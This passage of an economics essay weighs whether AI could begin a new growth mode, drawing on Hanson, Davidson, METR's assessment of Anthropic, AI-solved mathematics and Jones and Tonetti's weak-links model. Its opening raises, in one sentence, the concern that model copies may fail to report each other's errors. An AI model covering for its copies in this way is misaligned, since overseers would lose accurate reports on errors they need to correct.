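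Identical copies of a model also share its blind spots. Crawford raises this as a safety problem, since a model may fail to report the errors of its own copies, but it matters for research too. A thousand copies may all begin with the same idea, and so explore fewer ideas than a thousand scientists with different training. Useful research could then grow much less than the number of machines.

Crawford thinks AI could help a great deal in creating knowledge even if it never has deeper insights than people. Many inventions came from testing a very large number of possibilities. Selman Waksman's process screened more than ten thousand strains of microbes to find streptomycin and other antibiotics, and Carl Bosch's company tried tens of thousands of materials as catalysts for making fertiliser. Machines can already read papers and run simulations cheaply, but people still have to do physical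 work such as growing the microbes, at least until robots can run the laboratory.

Applying knowledge is likely to be the slowest step. A new version of a model can reach every user overnight, but a better power station design has no practical benefit until someone builds the station.

Hanson is unsure whether machine intelligence fits his theory that each jump in growth came from better diffusion of ideas. In 2022 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that his forecast of rapid growth from brain emulations had a different basis, which made it "a substantial deviation from prior trends". He still found emulations plausible as the next growth mode, but he also wondered about a new kind of language, direct transfer of brain states, or better economic incentives for spreading ideas.

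The doubt is justified for Hanson's 1998 model, in which general technology grows by 1% a year both before and after machines take over, and all the change comes from the supply of workers. It is weaker for AI that people can train and copy. People can copy what one model has learned to millions of others in an afternoon, with no loss, and that is surely diffusion. But computers and the internet also let people copy information almost for nothing, and Hanson lists electronic computing and communication among the advances that did not change the growth rate. To count as a new mode, AI would have to spread the ability to do things, whereas the internet mostly spread descriptions of how to do them.

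### When automated research makes growth accelerate

The growth models that followed Hanson's treat research as part of the economy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks whether world product could grow by more than 30% a year, the report's definition of explosive growth, by 2100. Davidson starts from two facts that seem to conflict. World growth has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years.

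His explanation is a loop like Kremer's. Kremer's loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI lets capital do the work of people, higher output can again lead to more workers and researchers, and machines multiply much faster than people. Crawford cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months at the end of 2024. That growth came partly from spending a rising share of the economy on chips, which cannot continue for long.

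A closed loop is not enough for acceleration, because ideas also become harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research speeds up research in others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The four economists put this more plainly in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, saying that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. If a dollar returned only 80 cents, and people put all of it back into AI, the successive returns would shrink towards zero and add up to $4. If it returned $1.10, each return would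 be larger than the one before.

A single technology is enough to show how the balance works. In the research equation from the industrial era, with the values that fit the American figures, research effort has to rise by 3% for every 1% improvement in technology to keep growth constant. That extra effort has to come from hiring if the researchers are human, but part of it comes automatically if research is automated, because better technology makes the AI researchers more capable and higher output pays for more of them. The next table assumes that technology initially grows by 2% a year.

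| Extra research effort from 1% better technology | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| 3% | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 3.5% | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |

A small difference in the strength of the loops therefore determines whether an economy slows down or accelerates. In the last row, growth is hyperbolic and technology would become infinite after 100 years. Researchers know the strength of these loops only roughly, and the difference between 2.5% and 3.5% is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

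Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, together with automating just 5% of the work in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that output becomes infinite, so the simulation can describe only the early part of the path, before physical limits take hold. In their model, bottlenecks do not change the result as long as machines keep taking over more tasks quickly enough, and the result depends heavily on that condition. The simulation shows what would follow from fully automated software research, but it can't show when, or whether, that will happen. AI that improves AI is the part of this loop in which automated researchers work on making better ones.

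A more specific objection concerns how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard models assume every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many researchers there already are. If each doubling raises the rate of progress by 41%, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, however many scientists work on it. The American data behind the usual estimates cover only a 23-fold rise in researchers, which is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a million-fold rise. The author still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, so the objection is mainly about its timing.

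### AI research in 2026

The best evidence on whether machines can do research comes from the companies that build them. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

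The main estimate, based on an index that combines many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. That analysis would have been the most useful part of the assessment for judging the growth models.

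How much of the speed-up is due to AI is disputed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more computing power. Allowing for this extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half.

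Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power doubles too, it takes only twice as much. Whether AI researchers or the chips that test their ideas get the credit matters little to the growth-mode argument, since money can buy more of both. But if research needs chips nearly as much as it needs labour, its speed depends on how fast people can build chip factories and data centres, which copying software does not speed up.

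OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. According to Udinmwen's summary of the main results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. The heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

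Success rates in these figures differ threefold within a single company's research, which fits a sea that rises unevenly better than one about to flood a plateau. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), described agents as succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

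None of this measures output outside the AI companies. The sales of OpenAI and Anthropic together equal about 0.1% of gross world product, so their research could double in speed without visibly affecting world growth. AI research also has unusual advantages, since a program either runs or fails, test scores are available within hours, and the whole experiment takes place on a computer. Success in AI research is good evidence for the second step of the argument in that kind of research, but much weaker evidence for it in medicine or construction.

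### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides a test outside AI companies' own research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

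The cost was also low. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results OpenAI released in October on 372 open problems, 63% of them full solutions. It estimates very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. Many of these problems had been open for decades, and no university could have hired enough mathematicians to attempt 4,000 at once.

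This is the strongest evidence so far that machines can create knowledge at a pace people cannot match. The knowledge also accumulates, since a theorem stays proved and later work can build on it. But mathematics is an even more favourable case than software. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. The results also fit poorly with Hanson's idea that diffusion drives each new mode, because here knowledge has been created faster than understanding of it has spread.

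The effect on the economy has been negligible so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and doesn't expect anyone to deploy the slightly faster method for a standard signal-processing calculation. He is confident that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them, unless people leave understanding and applying them to AI as well. Going from discovery to application could be slow in the industrial era. Newcomen's engine came 69 years after Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure. The growth-mode argument depends on machines shortening that interval too, and proofs alone cannot show whether they will.

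## AI as another general-purpose technology

Electric power transformed American homes and factories without changing the country's long-run growth rate. Many economists expect AI to have much the same effect. They think it could be the most important technology of the century and still belong to the industrial mode.

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it. The electric motor had all three traits. Factories had driven their machines by belts from a central steam engine. With a motor in each machine, engineers could rearrange the whole factory to suit the work, and the new layouts created demand for better motors. The light bulb alone had a more limited effect,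 because it let people work after dark but offered little further gain once every building had lamps.

A growth mode has to raise the growth rate and keep it higher, while a general-purpose technology may only stop growth from falling. Suppose a new technology adds one percentage point to yearly growth at first, and this contribution halves every 25 years as people use up the best applications. The technology eventually raises income by about 43%, but growth returns to its old rate. If a similar technology arrives every 25 years, together they eventually add between one and two percentage points to yearly growth. If they stop arriving, this contribution fades.

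### Two per cent a year since 1870

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, enough to multiply it roughly 20-fold in 150 years. Income fell far below this path during the Great Depression but returned to it within about a decade. Since 1870 Americans have also adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) treats faster growth as a distinct possibility despite this record, but it also describes a "business as usual" future in which growth stays at 2%. Jones points out, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, that several of these inventions also automated part of research, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

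Jones, who also devised the research equation for the industrial era, suggests that growth has stayed steady because new technologies arrived as older ones ran out of easy improvements. In an interview with Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), he says that growth would have slowed dramatically if Americans had electricity but had never developed engines or computers. Each new technology kept 2% growth going for perhaps another fifty years, and AI could be the next to do so. Jones calls this a hypothesis. It fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it is difficult to refute because nobody can observe an American economy without electricity.

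*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) points out that rising education and a rising share of spending on research have helped American growth since the 1950s, but neither can rise forever, so growth might slow without AI. AI might therefore have a large effect without making growth faster, because it would replace sources of growth that are running out.

Syverson (2026) points out that past general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth for a time. This is compatible with Jones's account, since a burst of ten or twenty years hardly changes a 150-year trend. A productivity boom in the 2030s would therefore not be enough to show that a new growth mode had begun.

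The steady American record is good evidence against the idea that any impressive invention raises the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Hanson also expects steady growth within a mode. A scholar in 1600 could have correctly compiled a similar list, with writing, iron, water mills and the printing press, while world population kept doubling about once a millennium. That record would have been a poor guide to growth over the next three centuries.

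### Weak links

According to Jones, someone with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a user in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones calls such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although its other parts were far more sophisticated. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer, whose population model traced growth under farming, to develop a theory of production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

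A job might take 30 hours, ten of them at a computer. If AI did the computer work instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so a worker could finish only 50% more jobs than before. Making the AI even better at the computer work would not raise output further.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and everything else stays the same. Output then multiplies by:

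(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, well below 1, the value at which the slowest tasks stop limiting growth. The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
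| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software at no cost would raise output by less than 1%, and unlimited mental work would raise it by 19%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1 or more, unlimited output of even one task would make total output infinite, which is one reason to think the elasticity is below 1.

The formula leaves out what displaced workers do next. Suppose equal numbers of people do mental and physical work, and all the mental workers move into physical work. At an elasticity of 0.3, output then rises by 48% instead of 19%. Even this larger gain happens only once, and the economy would normally grow that much in about twenty years.

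The result depends much more on the elasticity, *σ*, which nobody can measure directly. Most studies instead estimate how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of these studies that supports a value of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as an upper limit on *σ*, since firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks. Nordhaus's tests pointed to a value close to 1, at which weak links hold back output much less.

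Jones and Tonetti also find that the share of American private business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Their theory predicts this decline, because the price of something abundant falls faster than its quantity rises. Nordhaus instead measured information technology's share of all capital and found that it was slowly rising. Both measures cover a period when computers could do only a limited range of tasks.

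### How automation has contributed to growth

Jones and Tonetti describe automation as moving a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The switch itself adds almost nothing to output, because a firm makes it when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves.

To measure this gain, the two economists needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

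Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data and found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. If machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

The weakest part of the calculation is the list of automated tasks. If automation had proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The main historical finding therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated tasks such as painting cars. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would test the consistency of the answers but not their accuracy.

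### Two projections

The second half of the paper projects the process forward. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output pays for more ideas. The two projections differ in how fast machines improve.

| | Machines improve as they have in all private business | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
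| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Where growth eventually leads | about 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

The last row assumes that the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower projection, the two cases would be indistinguishable for about 75 years. Income per person in 2060 would be just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

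The paper's slower projection ends with growth of 19% a year, which would double output about every four years. By the first criterion for a growth mode, that would be a new mode, so the paper does not predict that AI will remain an ordinary general-purpose technology. The weak links delay the change but do not prevent it, unless some of them are permanent.

Whether growth settles down or explodes depends on the strength of the loop between ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

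strength = (*h* + *x*/(1−*σ*)) / *g*

*h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, *x* is the yearly automation rate, and *g* is current output growth. With values of 0.5%, 1.7%, 0.3 and 3%, the loop's strength is 0.98. Growth explodes when the strength exceeds 1, which requires an automation rate of 1.75%. This threshold is almost equal to the estimated rate, which could easily be wrong by half. The finding that growth accelerates slowly is firmer than any conclusion about whether it eventually explodes, because a loop with a strength only slightly above 1 would also take a very long time to produce fast growth.

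These numbers come from a March draft marked as preliminary, and they have already changed. By July the fast projection reached 13% growth in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from automation coming sooner than the paper projects. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he finished his article.

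### Can past automation predict AI?

Parameters from the past may not apply once machines can do most kinds of mental work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that ten years ago a growth economist would have recognised nearly everything in the model. The model draws on decades of data and gives no special weight to the last three to five years, when AI changed most. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, and either would change the parameters that govern how ideas grow. Robert Lucas gave a similar warning about using past relationships after their causes have changed.

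Coey also criticises the model's structure. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI. It also can't represent inventors who concentrate on whichever task is holding production back, where the reward would be largest. And it treats humans as the only workers, whereas firms could invest in digital workers and increase their number much faster than the population grows.

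The point about inventors is the most damaging because it concerns the weak links themselves. Digital workers would speed up growth only until they had filled every job they could do, then the remaining human tasks would limit it again. But if inventors can direct research at those tasks, the tasks won't stay slow for long. Carmakers would have a very strong reason to develop a robot that could thread wiring through a car body, which Jones says people still have to do. Such a robot would have been rewarded for decades, though, and nobody has built one yet, so a strong incentive does not guarantee a quick solution. Coey accepts that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

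In the fast projection, which is easier to compare with actual growth, income per person grows by 4.2% a year at first and by more than 6% a year by 2030. The output of American nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.7% a year since the end of 2019, and output per person has grown more slowly. So far, machines in general have not improved the way computers have.

### The pace of organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from people deciding to adopt them. Different factors limit how fast each can happen. They expect the economic effects to take decades even if methods improve quickly.

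Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they do not mean it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They reject the idea that AI will determine its own effects on society, and think that people and institutions can remain in control of it.

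The position has developed as AI has improved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Many critics of AI forecasts stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask how regulators and researchers could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulations.

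They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this distinction, because a computer can check a proof. But the gap shows only where AI is behind now, and the agents may do better when Kapoor and colleagues repeat the test with newer models.

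Firms have bought AI quickly, as Anthropic's sales show, so the delay must come mainly after the purchase. A hospital can subscribe to a model in a day, but changing who may approve a treatment takes much longer. Moll and Imas likewise accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but expect this to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

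Slow adoption is a good argument against explosive growth within ten years, but a much weaker one against AI eventually bringing a new growth mode, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what comes after the next few decades. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. Economists who believe in growth modes would accept the comparison, because they think the Industrial Revolution began the current mode.

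### A new method of inventing

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern take an intermediate view in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). They argue that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, could be both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of inventing". The second idea comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid maize. Breeders had found a method they could use repeatedly to produce better maize for each locality, rather than a single better plant.

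This view places AI closer to a growth mode than the comparison with electricity does. A new way to create knowledge meets the second criterion for a mode, and historians could recognise it without growth figures. But microscopes, research laboratories and computers were also new methods of inventing, and American growth stayed near 2% after all of them. The laboratory may have helped raise growth to that rate, and this is the best precedent for a larger effect.

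The research equation shows why a better method may raise growth only temporarily. In the earlier example, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and ideas grow by 1.33%. If AI suddenly made every researcher twice as productive, ideas would grow by 2.67% a year. But researchers would then use up the easier discoveries faster, and growth would fall back toward 1.33%.

| Years after research productivity doubles | Growth of ideas per year |
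|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1.4% |

If AI doubled research productivity once, the stock of ideas would eventually be 26% larger than without AI, but it would grow no faster. AI's effect would therefore resemble that of a strong earlier general-purpose technology.

To begin a new growth mode, AI would have to do more than make human researchers better at their work. It could keep raising research productivity year after year, or it could do the research itself, so that the number of researchers grew as fast as firms could build computers. The models of accelerating growth describe the second possibility. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's view that AI is a "method of inventing" could apply to a tool that helps scientists or a machine that replaces them, so accepting it does not settle whether AI is a mode.

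### What would separate the two views

Lasting growth above the historical range in the leading economies would be the most direct evidence of a new mode. It has to appear in the leading economies because poorer countries can grow very quickly by adopting methods that others already use. It also has to last because a general-purpose technology could raise growth temporarily. If AI at first added three percentage points to a baseline of 2%, and this contribution halved every 25 years, growth would start at 5% but be back near 2% within a century. AI would then be an extraordinary general-purpose technology rather than a new mode, but nobody could tell the difference for the first decade or two.

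The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, gives the latest figures for output per hour in American business outside farming.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at a yearly rate | 4.9% |

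Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, but at almost exactly its average pace since 1947. Jones's account predicts this for a new technology that offsets the decline of older ones, though a new growth mode would look the same in its first years. The figure for a single quarter means little. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the first estimate was 3.6% and that growth in the previous quarter was only 2.1%.

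A second test is whether research output per unit of input, which Jones (2025) still describes as falling, begins to rise. The input must include computing and laboratories as well as people. Otherwise, a firm that replaced a hundred scientists with an expensive data centre would seem to have made its remaining scientists far more productive. Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026, but it also had much more computing power for experiments, so its output per unit of total input rose less than its pace of progress.

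Bloom and colleagues' 2020 estimates of research productivity are still the main figures for the whole American economy, and they end before modern AI. A lasting rise in research productivity would be strong evidence that AI had changed how people discover things. But a new growth mode does not require such a rise, because growth could speed up if machine researchers multiplied fast enough, even while each discovery took more effort than the last.

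The most distinctive sign would be growth that no longer depended on the number of people working. In the third quarter of 2026, output in the American nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change, and employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. Since 2019, hours have grown by 0.4% a year. Such figures are ordinary for an industrial economy, in which rising productivity has always let output grow faster than hours.

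Workers' share of output is more informative, since it should approach zero if machines can do everything. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall is consistent with machines taking over more of production, but it began long before modern AI. Other changes, such as greater market power for large firms, can also reduce workers' share. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, capital's share stays roughly constant in the middle case, so a rapid further fall in workers' share would suggest that the weak links were limiting output less.

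The number of human researchers matters even more than the number of workers, because it is the long-run source of growth in existing models. The test has to cover the whole world, since a country with fewer researchers could keep growing by using ideas from abroad. If the leading economies kept growing at 2% or more for decades while the world's human research workforce shrank, machines would almost certainly be supplying the ideas. As long as that workforce keeps growing, we cannot tell from growth figures alone how much of the work machines are doing.
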